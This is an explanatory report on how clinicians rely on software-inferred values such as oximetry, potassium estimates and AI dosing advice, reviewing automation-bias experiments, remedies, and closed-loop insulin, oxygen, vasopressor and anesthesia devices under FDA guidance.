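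The same check would be useful for the IDO2 index, which uses arterial saturation as an input. If the oximeter reads three points too high, a model that subtracts the tissues' oxygen use from that reading will also estimate venous saturation about three points too high, unless other data correct it. A hospital could look for this error by comparing the index with venous blood samples from children of different skin tones, provided it measures skin tone and has enough samples from each group.

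## Why clinicians follow a wrong value

A doctor who withholds oxygen because an oximeter reads 95% is usually right to do so, since most such readings are close to the true value. If the true saturation is 87%, the decision may still have been reasonable given what the doctor could see, even if it looks careless afterward. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and to ignore or not look for evidence against it. Relying on a generally accurate device is not automation bias, even when the device is wrong.

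One way to tell the two apart is to compare the risk of trusting a value with the cost of checking it. Let p be the probability that the value is wrong enough to change the treatment, given everything the clinician knows about the patient. Let L be the harm from acting on a wrong value and C the cost of a check, including delay and any risk to the patient. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Suppose the harm from acting on a wrong potassium estimate is 50 times the cost of a blood test. For a patient who looks well, the probability p that the estimate is wrong might be 1 in 100. The expected harm is then half the cost of the test, and accepting the estimate is justified. If the patient becomes weak and develops an irregular pulse, p might rise to 1 in 10. The expected harm is now five times the cost of the test, and a doctor who still doesn't order one is showing automation bias. Nobody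 does this calculation at the bedside, but an investigator who later judges the decision has to make much the same comparison.

### False alerts and missing alerts

An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, for example giving a child a drug because the IDO2 index is falsely high. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software did not flag it, as when staff delay a blood sample because the index is falsely low.

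Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error in 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Every patient's list contained one medicine clearly dangerous for that patient. In a third of the scenarios the software gave no alerts, in a third it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine, and in a third it did not flag the dangerous medicine but warned against a safe one. The instructions said that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students should always check them against a drug reference built into the system.

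| Software's alerts | Dangerous medicine missed | Safe medicine left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students did worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts, although they could have found the correct answer with one click. The false alert may also have caused some of the omissions, because someone who has just removed one medicine may feel they have found the problem.

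The same figures show why people rely on such software. If it is wrong in a fraction q of scenarios, students will miss 8.3% × (1 − q) + 77.8% × q of the dangerous medicines. This is less than the 49.1% they miss unaided as long as q is below about 59%. For safe medicines left out, the corresponding limit is under 4%. So software that was wrong in a tenth of scenarios would still prevent many dangerous prescriptions, but more patients would go without a medicine they need. This calculation assumes that students would behave the same way at any error rate, which is doubtful, but it shows that a single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge whether reliance is justified.

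### Why a number is harder to question than a recommendation

A doctor who reads a recommendation to double the norepinephrine can compare it with the dose they would have chosen, but they have no estimate of their own to compare with an inferred potassium of 4.1 mmol/L. The monitor also shows inferred values in the same typeface and units as measured ones. Doctors then use the inferred value to form their own judgment, so if it is wrong, the plan they would use to check the software's advice may already contain the error.

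Checking is also more burdensome, because it may require the blood sample or catheter that the estimate was meant to spare the patient. In the formula above, a large C justifies accepting a value that the clinician would reject if checking were easy.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more to an output as it becomes harder to verify. Lyell and colleagues' experiment did not test what happens when the check itself is slow or invasive. Their students did no worse in complex scenarios than in simple ones, which seems to contradict the review, but the complex scenarios had eight medicines instead of three, and the drug reference was equally easy to open in both.

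Clinicians do not always make even an easy check. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of ECG machines that had wrongly printed a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians could have reread the tracing, but they accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Rereading the tracing would not help much with a potassium level inferred from an ECG, because nobody can read a concentration off it with any precision.

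It is therefore plausible that clinicians question inferred values less than they question recommendations, but nobody seems to have tested this directly by showing some clinicians an inferred value and others a recommendation based on it. The main experiments used recommended doses or suggested diagnoses.

### Safe and unsafe advice in a simulated ward

The most realistic of these experiments, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), took place at Imperial College London. One at a time, 38 intensive care physicians entered a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The patients had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which blood pressure often falls. For each of six patients, the physician examined the mannequin and the data and chose doses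 of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI system's advice, and the physician chose again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the advice.

The researchers had invented the advice. It was safe for four patients and an extreme overdose or underdose for two, such as a steep increase in norepinephrine for a patient with leaky, infected heart valves and high blood pressure. The physicians believed that the system was real and had done well on past records, but that nobody had tested it on current patients.

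Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion as stops raises the 83% to 92%. The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, which slightly overstates how well physicians told unsafe recommendations from safe ones, because the 29% excludes such requests. The 92% also assumes that senior colleagues would have rejected the unsafe advice, since none actually gave an opinion.

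Festor and colleagues also measured how far the advice pulled each dose, using

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

If a physician first chose 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the system advised 0.50, and the physician settled on 0.14, the influence would be 0.04 / 0.40, or 0.1. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But unsafe advice was much further from physicians' planned doses, so the same influence meant a larger change. Norepinephrine doses shifted by 0.08 on average after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Some of that shift presumably came from physicians who accepted the advice or asked for help, so it does not show how much physicians who refused the advice changed their doses.

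Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked, but gave usable data for only 19 of the 38. These physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, so they noticed that something was odd. They did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient any more than they did after safe advice, perhaps because they had just studied all three. But when a value is inferred, going back to the other data is often the only way to find the error without a new test.

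In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Only two of the 38 physicians changed their decision, both junior doctors who had stopped the unsafe advice and then allowed it. This small sample suggests that physicians mostly withstand pressure from a colleague, but that a second person at the bedside can contribute to an error as well as catch one.

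The 83% probably overstates how often physicians would catch a wrong value in practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians had no time pressure or competing patients, and they had committed to their own dose before they saw the advice. An inferred mean pressure of 68 when the true value is 55 is also a dangerous error, but 68 looks plausible.

### Whether explanations help

Many developers hope that software which shows its reasons will help users spot its mistakes, and some regulatory guidance has called for explanations on these grounds. The Imperial system displayed four kinds:

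- how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives
- the change in the patient's risk of death that the system expected
- the five inputs that had counted most
- the three past cases that had influenced the system most

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues report that physicians looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study had too few physicians to rule out a real one. Physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness were also unrelated to how much they had looked at it, which is a reason to distrust surveys in which clinicians praise explanations.

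However, this was not a fair test of explanations. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so studying them closely would not have helped a physician recognize the unsafe dose.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a larger and better test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without a model, three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with those of a deliberately biased model. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image.

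| Model's predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the 73.0% that clinicians scored unaided. Explanations recovered only about two points of the loss from the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may therefore have helped modestly, but they clearly did not solve the problem. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly showed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians mostly did not use this evidence that the model was faulty.

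Without explanations, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, almost four times the 2.9 points by which the ordinary model raised it. A model that behaved like the biased one for more than about 20% of patients (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)), and like the ordinary one for the rest, would therefore leave clinicians less accurate on average than no model. A fault of this kind can harm one group of patients yet go unnoticed in an overall accuracy figure, much as oximeter errors affect patients with dark skin.

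Other studies of explanations have had similar or mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation could easily be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping* notes that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. None of these explanations showed users that the model was missing data or using old data, which may be more useful to know when a value is inferred.

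### Training and experience

Most of the clinicians in these studies had not been specifically taught how AI fails, so training is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT, a chatbot based on a large language model (software trained on text to produce more text). For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

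The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group whose advice included errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores include three cases in which both groups had error-free advice. If those cases were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where they occurred.

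Trained physicians can evidently still go wrong when the advice is wrong. But the trial doesn't show that training is useless, because every participant was trained and untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI, and part of the 14-point difference comes from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. Even a physician who ignored ChatGPT would have scored below colleagues who used correct advice. Lyell and colleagues and Jabbour and colleagues both included unaided comparisons, so their results are stronger evidence that wrong output makes people perform worse than they would alone.

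Clinical experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In the Imperial simulation, junior and senior physicians stopped unsafe advice about equally often, but juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% of the time, against 28% for seniors). A junior doctor who knows they are unsure may therefore be safe enough if someone senior is available. At night, that depends on the hospital.

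### From experiments to real patients

These experiments apply only partly to bedside numbers. In all of them, the participant could have found the error using information already available in a chart, an X-ray or a drug reference. With an inferred venous saturation or lactate, the decisive information often does not exist until someone orders a test, so clinicians would probably catch fewer errors. But a number leaves the choice of treatment open. A doctor who sees a falsely normal potassium may still treat a patient whose other results are alarming, which reduces the effect of the error.

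The experiments also used artificially high error rates. In most of them, the advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of assisted cases, and an approved product should do much better. Frequent errors may have made participants suspicious. If so, people would follow a device that has been right for months more readily than the studies suggest. The mammogram experiment imitated such a record only briefly, with ten correct suggestions at the start. Intensive care staff also see an inferred value continuously during a long shift, and their attention may fall further if the software controls the treatment too.

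There is less evidence from real patients than the number of products suggests. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviews ten randomized trials with about 100,000 patients, found in a search up to November 2025. Five tested AI and five tested other decision support. Eight improved some part of the process of care, such as how early staff noticed a patient getting worse, but only two reported fewer deaths. Most did not consistently improve patient outcomes.

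Many of the trials did not fully report how clinicians interacted with the software, which makes a lack of benefit hard to explain, as in the kidney-injury trial of the Hypotension Prediction Index. Clinicians may have ignored good output or followed bad output, and a hospital would need to respond differently to each.

The emergency department trial of potassium alerts, which Kaur and colleagues describe, comes closest to testing how clinicians respond to an inferred value. Doctors treated correctly flagged patients sooner, so they acted on the inference. The alert also missed many patients, including about two thirds of those with low potassium. If doctors had taken the absence of an alert as reassurance, they might have treated fewer patients for high potassium when the alert was in use. Treatment rates were similar in the two arms, which suggests that any such effect was not large, though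 missed patients may still have waited longer.

### Ignored alerts and rejected advice

Doctors and nurses also disregard software that is right. In the Imperial simulation, physicians stopped about 44 safe recommendations and let about 13 unsafe ones through. In practice, the imbalance would be much greater because most advice from a decent system is acceptable. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and physicians stop the same proportions as in the simulation. They would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and about 284 of the 980 safe ones, so about 6% of the advice they rejected would be unsafe.

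The 284 decisions would not necessarily be mistakes. Nobody knows the best dose of fluid or norepinephrine for a given patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own doses varied widely before they saw any advice. A safe recommendation might still be slightly worse than the physician's plan. But if the software were better than the physicians on average, as its developers hope, rejecting it this often would waste much of its benefit.

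*Deciding with the machine*, a commentary on nursing, describes a nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she has examined and found stable. After weeks of false alarms, dismissing the alert becomes a reflex, which is known as alert fatigue. This can easily happen even when the alert has some value. If one alert in five is correct, as in the earlier IDO2 example, and alerts are independent, the chance of ten false ones in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Some nurses will see such a run in their first weeks and reasonably conclude that the alert is useless.

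A clinician may dismiss an alert for reasons other than fatigue, and doing so is an error only if a further look was worth the trouble. An anesthesiologist who declines to treat after a Hypotension Prediction Index alarm may have noticed that the surgeon has just stopped pressing on a vein. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues observe in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) that clinicians often find that such software flags irrelevant patients or ones whose problem they already know about. It tends to be most accurate on straightforward cases and least helpful on the difficult ones where clinicians want support. According to the paper, no AI system for recommending sepsis treatment has entered practice, partly because the advice did not fit the way experts decide.

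Doctors may also fail to benefit from software that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, a random half of them with access to a language model. Access did not significantly improve their scores, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors probably discounted good answers. Others may not have known how to query the model, which is a different problem from ignoring a number on a monitor.

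Results like this have led some people to doubt that human review always makes AI safer. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 article in *JAMA* that raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy, because physicians misjudge when to trust a model. For an inferred value, much depends on the clinician's evidence. Overruling a fairly accurate potassium estimate on a hunch could well make things worse, but not if a blood test contradicts it.

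### Which remedies have experimental support

Some evidence supports having clinicians form their own judgment before they see the software's output. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports experiments in which physicians deferred more to a language model if they saw its suggestion before reaching a view. The Imperial physicians chose a dose first, which may be one reason they caught most of the unsafe advice, though the study had no comparison group that saw the advice at the start. Judging first doesn't fully protect clinicians from wrong advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. The method also suits a recommendation better than a monitor, because a monitor can't withhold a patient's blood pressure until the nurse has estimated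 it. A hospital could use it for values that matter at one moment, for example by asking a doctor on a ward round to write down how likely low venous saturation is before opening the index.

Forced confirmation, in which the software makes the user respond before continuing, looks weaker. Lyell and colleagues' system already required students to remove the medicine or give a reason for keeping it, and its alert linked to the drug reference. The students followed nearly all the correct alerts, but also most of the false ones. Asking for a reason only from those who disagree makes agreement the easier choice. Requiring evidence whether the user agrees or disagrees, or a recent blood result before a drug dose, might work better, but that would need its own trial.

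Nudges, which change how software presents a choice without removing any option, can make clinicians act on predictions. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a US study by Manz and colleagues with 20,506 patients, in which a machine-learning model prompted clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about their wishes. Documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.62, well below the 4.4 that those percentages imply, so something besides the prompts probably contributed to the rise. The study is good evidence that nudges can reduce under-reliance. But a nudge encourages clinicians to act even when the prediction is wrong, and an unnecessary vasopressor does far more harm than an unnecessary conversation. When software infers a value, nudging clinicians to order a blood test would be safer than nudging them to treat.

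The evidence that consulting a second person helps is indirect. Junior physicians at Imperial often asked for senior help after receiving unsafe advice, and senior review might well have stopped them from following it, but the only colleague who took part persuaded two of them to accept it. Two doctors looking at the same wrong saturation value may also agree because neither has better information, so a colleague helps more by bringing a new measurement than by offering another opinion.

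No one has yet properly tested training against no training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong, and a pause by clinicians when the output conflicts with the patient's condition. Practice at catching errors seems more promising than a lecture about them, since the warning Lyell and colleagues gave their students had so little effect. In proper tests, explanations of the software's output have not reliably protected clinicians from its errors.

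None of these studies tested a remedy against wrong inferred values in real patients. A hospital that installs such software and tells staff to use their judgment is assuming that people review AI output effectively and consistently. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that they do not always do so. The hospital can test this assumption on its own wards by taking blood samples at set times, including when the estimate looks normal, and checking how often staff had already noticed the errors that the samples reveal.

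## When a device acts on the estimate without a clinician

A nurse who reads a wrong oxygen saturation may still notice that the patient looks gray. A closed-loop device relies only on its sensors, and it changes the dose whether or not anyone is watching. Such devices often control oxygen, glucose and blood pressure more tightly than staff can by hand. But if the sensor reads too high or too low, feedback holds the patient at the wrong level instead of correcting the error.

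### How the loop works

The FDA divides a closed-loop device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, which is the pump, ventilator or valve that delivers the treatment. In automatic oxygen delivery, light passing through a finger produces a signal, and an estimator uses the signal to estimate oxygen saturation. The controller compares this estimate with the target a clinician has set and adjusts the flow of oxygen. The patient's saturation changes in response, the sensor registers the change, and the cycle repeats. Feedback lets the controller respond to a fall in saturation without information about its cause.

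FDA distinguishes the quantity a device should control from the feedback variable its sensor supplies. For a newborn on oxygen, the quantity to control is the saturation of the arterial blood, and the feedback variable is an oximeter's estimate of it. FDA counts the estimating software as part of the sensor, so the controller receives an inferred value in the same form as a measured one.

Many controllers use proportional-integral control, which sets the dose u as

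u(t) = K_P · e(t) + K_I · ∫ e(t) dt

Here e is the error, meaning the target minus the displayed value, and K_P and K_I are constants that engineers choose. Suppose the target is 94% and the oximeter reads 90%, an error of 4 points. If K_P is 0.25, the first term immediately supplies 1 liter of oxygen a minute. If K_I is 0.05 per minute, the second term adds another 0.2 liters a minute for each minute the error stays at 4 points, and it keeps growing until the error disappears. The first term is then zero, and the accumulated second term supplies the steady flow the patient needs. Some devices add a third term for how fast the error is changing, which makes them proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers.

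Model-predictive control uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast, for example, glucose over the next few hours under different insulin doses. The software picks the sequence of doses with the best forecast, gives only the first dose, and plans again when the next reading arrives. This suits insulin because it keeps acting for hours after the pump delivers it, so a controller that reacted only to the present glucose could easily give too much.

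Other devices follow a table of rules taken from clinical guidelines. FDA points out that a trial may have tested such rules with one dose change an hour, while the device changes the dose much more often. The manufacturer then has to consider whether the trial's results still apply.

### Why feedback cannot correct a biased sensor

Let T be the target, y the true value and b the sensor's bias, so that the display shows y + b. The integral term keeps changing the dose as long as the display differs from the target. The dose can therefore settle only when y + b = T, which means

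y = T − b

The table shows a hypothetical patient whose saturation is 88% without extra oxygen and rises 1.5 points for each liter per minute of oxygen. If the target is 94% and the oximeter reads 3 points high, the patient's true saturation settles at 91%.

| | Accurate oximeter | Oximeter reads 3 points high |
|---|---|---|
| Display before treatment | 88% | 91% |
| Flow at which the controller settles | 4 liters a minute | 2 liters a minute |
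| Display after treatment | 94% | 94% |
| True saturation after treatment | 94% | 91% |

A faster controller would only bring the patient to 91% sooner. The controller also cannot detect the bias from its own data, because another patient with an accurate oximeter and slightly better lungs would produce exactly the same readings at the same flows. Model-predictive control has the same problem, since its forecasts start from the biased reading.

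A sensor that reads too low causes the opposite error. If a faulty glucose sensor reads 40 mg/dL low, an insulin pump with a target of 120 holds the true glucose at about 160.

Shrinkage makes the error depend on the target. In the earlier blood pressure example, the average estimate was 80 + 0.49 × (true pressure − 80). If one patient's estimate followed that line, a pump that kept the display at 65 mmHg would leave the true pressure at about 49 mmHg. A controller can therefore do serious harm even if the estimate's average error over all patients is zero, because it always drives the patient toward one reading.

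### Insulin delivery

Among devices that act on an estimate without a clinician, automated insulin delivery systems are the furthest advanced in routine use. They adjust an insulin pump using a continuous sensor's estimate of blood glucose. The FDA approved the first, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. It used a form of PID control to adjust insulin every five minutes toward a preset glucose level such as 120 mg/dL, according to *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*. The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards recommend automated delivery as the preferred method for everyone with type 1 diabetes, as *Comparative Effectiveness of Continuous Subcutaneous Insulin Infusion Versus Multiple Daily Injections* notes.

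The evidence for automated insulin delivery is good. *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* cites the iDCL trial, in which automated delivery raised the time patients spent in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, without an increase in severe episodes of low glucose. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of randomized trials, found gains of 9 to 12 percentage points in children, with the largest gains in the youngest.

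Time in range normally comes from a glucose sensor, so a biased sensor could inflate it. HbA1c, a laboratory test that reflects average blood glucose over roughly three months, does not depend on the sensor. In the ADAPT trial, automated delivery lowered HbA1c by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for intensive injections with a glucose sensor. The improvement is therefore real and not just a change in the sensor's readings.

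Most of these systems are only partly automatic. *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* explains that users of hybrid systems generally still have to request a dose matched to the carbohydrate in each meal. The user also stays near the device and usually knows how they feel, which is less true of a sick patient in a hospital.

Hospital use of automated insulin delivery is newer. Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues (2026), in *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring*, describe three randomized trials in which it increased the time patients' glucose stayed between 100 and 180 mg/dL by 20 to 30 percentage points. They support letting patients keep using their own system on the ward if they can manage it safely. They advise against its use in diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous shortage of insulin, or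 when neither the patient nor the staff can manage it. They also recommend that hospitals still check the sensor with their ordinary blood glucose meter when there is reason to.

### Oxygen delivery and ventilation

In automatic oxygen delivery, the inferred value is arterial saturation. The SAVE-O2 AI trial tested a Danish device, the O2matic PRO100, in 300 adults at four US hospitals who needed 1 to 10 liters of oxygen a minute. Critical Care Reviews' *Autonomous Oxygen Titration for Maintaining Normoxemia in Acutely Ill Adults* (2026) reports that patients on the device spent 85% of the time with an oximeter reading between 90 and 96%, compared with 63% under manual care. Most of the gain came from avoiding excess oxygen. Readings were above 96% for 9% of the time with the device and 29% without it, and below 88% for 2.0% of the time with the device and 3.6% without it.

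The advantage makes sense because staff typically assessed patients every one to two hours in intensive care and every four to eight hours on ordinary wards. Kelley (2026) reports in *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients* that staff also made fewer manual adjustments. The FDA had not cleared the device, so the researchers used it under an investigational device exemption.

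Each patient wore two oximeters, usually one on each hand. In *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults*, Douin reports that the device used a Nonin sensor, while the hospitals' own were from Masimo or Medtronic. The gain in time on target was 28 points when measured by the sensor that controlled the device, but 14 points when measured by the hospital's sensor.

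We would expect a gap of about this size from the derivation above. Suppose a perfect controller holds its own oximeter's reading at 93% in every patient. Suppose also that each brand has a fixed bias in each patient, which varies across patients with a standard deviation of 2 points and is independent of the other brand's bias. The controlling oximeter would then show every patient between 90 and 96%. An exact blood test would put 87% of patients in that range, and the second oximeter would put only 71% there, because its own bias adds to that of the first. So the controlling sensor overstates the device's performance, while a second imperfect sensor understates it. Staff providing manual care presumably went by the hospital's oximeter, so measuring with that oximeter would favor manual care in the same way. The true gain is probably between 14 and 28 points, which is still large.

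When an oximeter reads too high, tight control removes most of a useful safety margin. Patients under manual care often receive extra oxygen, which gives some protection to anyone whose true saturation is lower than the display. With one of the home oximeters that Martin and colleagues tested, a controller would hold true saturation up to about 1.5 points lower in patients with dark skin than in patients with light skin. SAVE-O2 AI found a similar benefit across skin tones, but it measured that benefit with oximeters, which cannot reveal this effect. A slightly higher target would restore the margin without the wide swings of manual care.

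Better readings have not yet led to clearly better outcomes. In SAVE-O2 AI, 14 of 152 patients on the device progressed to respiratory failure, compared with 11 of 148 under manual care. Four patients died in the device group and five in the manual group. The trial was too small to support firm conclusions about either outcome.

Oxygen saturation fluctuates constantly in premature babies, and *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* cites studies in which newborns were within the target range only 16 to 64% of the time. Earlier trials had shown that automatic oxygen control increases this time. Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, randomized 1,082 extremely premature infants at 32 units to test whether it also prevents harm. Death or a major complication occurred in 39% of infants with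 automatic control and 41% with manual control. The confidence interval is compatible with a moderate benefit, but a large one is unlikely. Staff reported four serious software incidents, none with apparent harm. Franz and colleagues think units might reasonably use automatic control to reduce workload if the algorithms are tested first.

Closed-loop control is also not always tighter than manual control. *Automated control of inspired oxygen* (2026) compared it with a strict manual protocol in 195 patients on ventilators after injury or surgery. The median patient spent 30% of the time within two points of the target oxygen saturation under automatic control and 37% under manual control, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse. However, saturation fell below 88% at some point in 22% of patients under automatic control and 38% under manual control. Avoiding dangerous extremes is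 different from staying near the target, and probably matters more.

Some commercial ventilators control breathing as well as oxygen. *Ventilator-Associated Lung Injury* describes IntelliVent-ASV, which uses the carbon dioxide at the end of each breath to adjust how much air the patient breathes per minute, and an oximeter to adjust oxygen. It uses both signals in place of blood values, and the gap between exhaled and arterial carbon dioxide tends to widen in diseased lungs. In a trial of 1,201 adults, *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), patients had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator with this mode and 16.3 with conventional care, a difference that was not significant. The quality of ventilation was better with the automated mode.

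### Vasopressors and anesthesia

Closed-loop vasopressor pumps usually have the best input of these devices, because a catheter can measure arterial pressure directly. They remain mostly a research tool. In *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026) pooled trials and found that automatic control increased time in the target pressure range by about 34 percentage points and reduced time with low pressure by 18 points. These are large improvements, but the six trials in the review had only 215 patients in total, and several lasted just two to four hours. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found no significant difference in complications.

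A pump that worked from a finger sensor's estimate of blood pressure would be riskier. Because vasopressors can change the light signal, the sensor's bias could vary with the dose. If the drug made the estimate too low, the controller would give more of the drug, which would push the estimate further below the true pressure.

In closed-loop anesthesia, software infers the depth of unconsciousness, usually as the bispectral index. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* describes a trial in 119 children in which automatic control of the anesthetic propofol kept the index between 40 and 60 for more of the time than anesthesiologists did by hand. Because the index both controlled the pump and measured its success, the trial shows that the controller works but not that the children were more reliably unconscious.

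Muscle relaxants can cause falsely low readings, which are particularly dangerous here because a controller would respond by cutting the propofol. Robotic systems already give both drugs. In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, a Japanese trial, the AsisTIVA system controlled propofol, an opioid and a muscle relaxant together. Setting a minimum propofol rate would reduce the danger, as would checking the patient's muscle activity before the controller lowers the dose.

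A control loop can also keep its own variable on target while another is off target. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* reports a trial in burn surgery where software gave the opioid remifentanil according to an index of the body's response to pain. The bispectral index was on target only 37% of the time, similar to the 43% under standard care, and half the time it indicated excessively deep anesthesia.

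### What FDA recommends to manufacturers

FDA's 2023 guidance covers all these kinds of device. Its recommendations are not binding, and manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. On sensors, FDA advises manufacturers to establish how closely the feedback variable follows the controlled quantity across the intended patients and to quantify where that relationship no longer holds. For anesthesia, it mentions the effect of muscle relaxants on EEG readings. It also advises manufacturers to examine delays, poor signals and changes in accuracy across the measuring range. Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, reports that FDA added calibration drift at GE's request and sensor failure at Medtronic's.

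A controller may need a more accurate sensor than a bedside monitor does. When a manufacturer builds an existing monitor into its device, FDA recommends that the manufacturer check the monitor's recalls and adverse event reports. The manufacturer should also have a process for noticing when another company changes a component. For example, an insulin pump manufacturer should track problems with the glucose sensors its pumps use, even if it does not make those sensors.

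A device enters a fallback mode when it detects a fault and stops normal control. If a sensor disconnects, for instance, a drug pump might sound an alarm and continue at a preset rate until someone takes over. The safest rate depends on the drug, since suddenly stopping a vasopressor can be dangerous, while continuing a high dose of insulin can be worse than stopping it. FDA advises manufacturers to allow for the time a user needs to respond, and to limit the dose, the total given over time and how fast the dose can change.

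Fallback modes help only if the device recognizes the fault. A missing signal is easy to recognize, a poor one is harder, and a steady bias of 3 points looks like normal operation. In SAVE-O2 AI, a poor oximeter signal led the device to raise one sleeping patient's oxygen to 15 liters a minute, the most it could deliver, and the patient then had a nosebleed. The investigators afterward required humidified oxygen at flows above 8 liters a minute, which protects the nose but does not stop the device from responding to a bad signal.

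Manufacturers can test a controller on animals, on a simulated patient, or with the real pump and sensor connected to a simulated patient. Simulation lets them try thousands of combinations of illness and malfunction, including some too dangerous for a clinical trial. But a simulated sensor has a bias only if the engineers give it one, and a test with only random noise would not show how the controller responds to a lasting bias, which is the central weakness of feedback. Lenz noted that clinical testing was not a major focus of the 2021 draft, and the final version gives no specific advice on clinical studies because the devices vary so much.

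FDA names four risks from the way people use automation:

- complacency, or monitoring a device less carefully because one has little suspicion of error
- automation bias
- loss of situational awareness, when users no longer have a full picture of the patient or the device
- skill degradation, when users lose the ability to make decisions that the device normally makes for them

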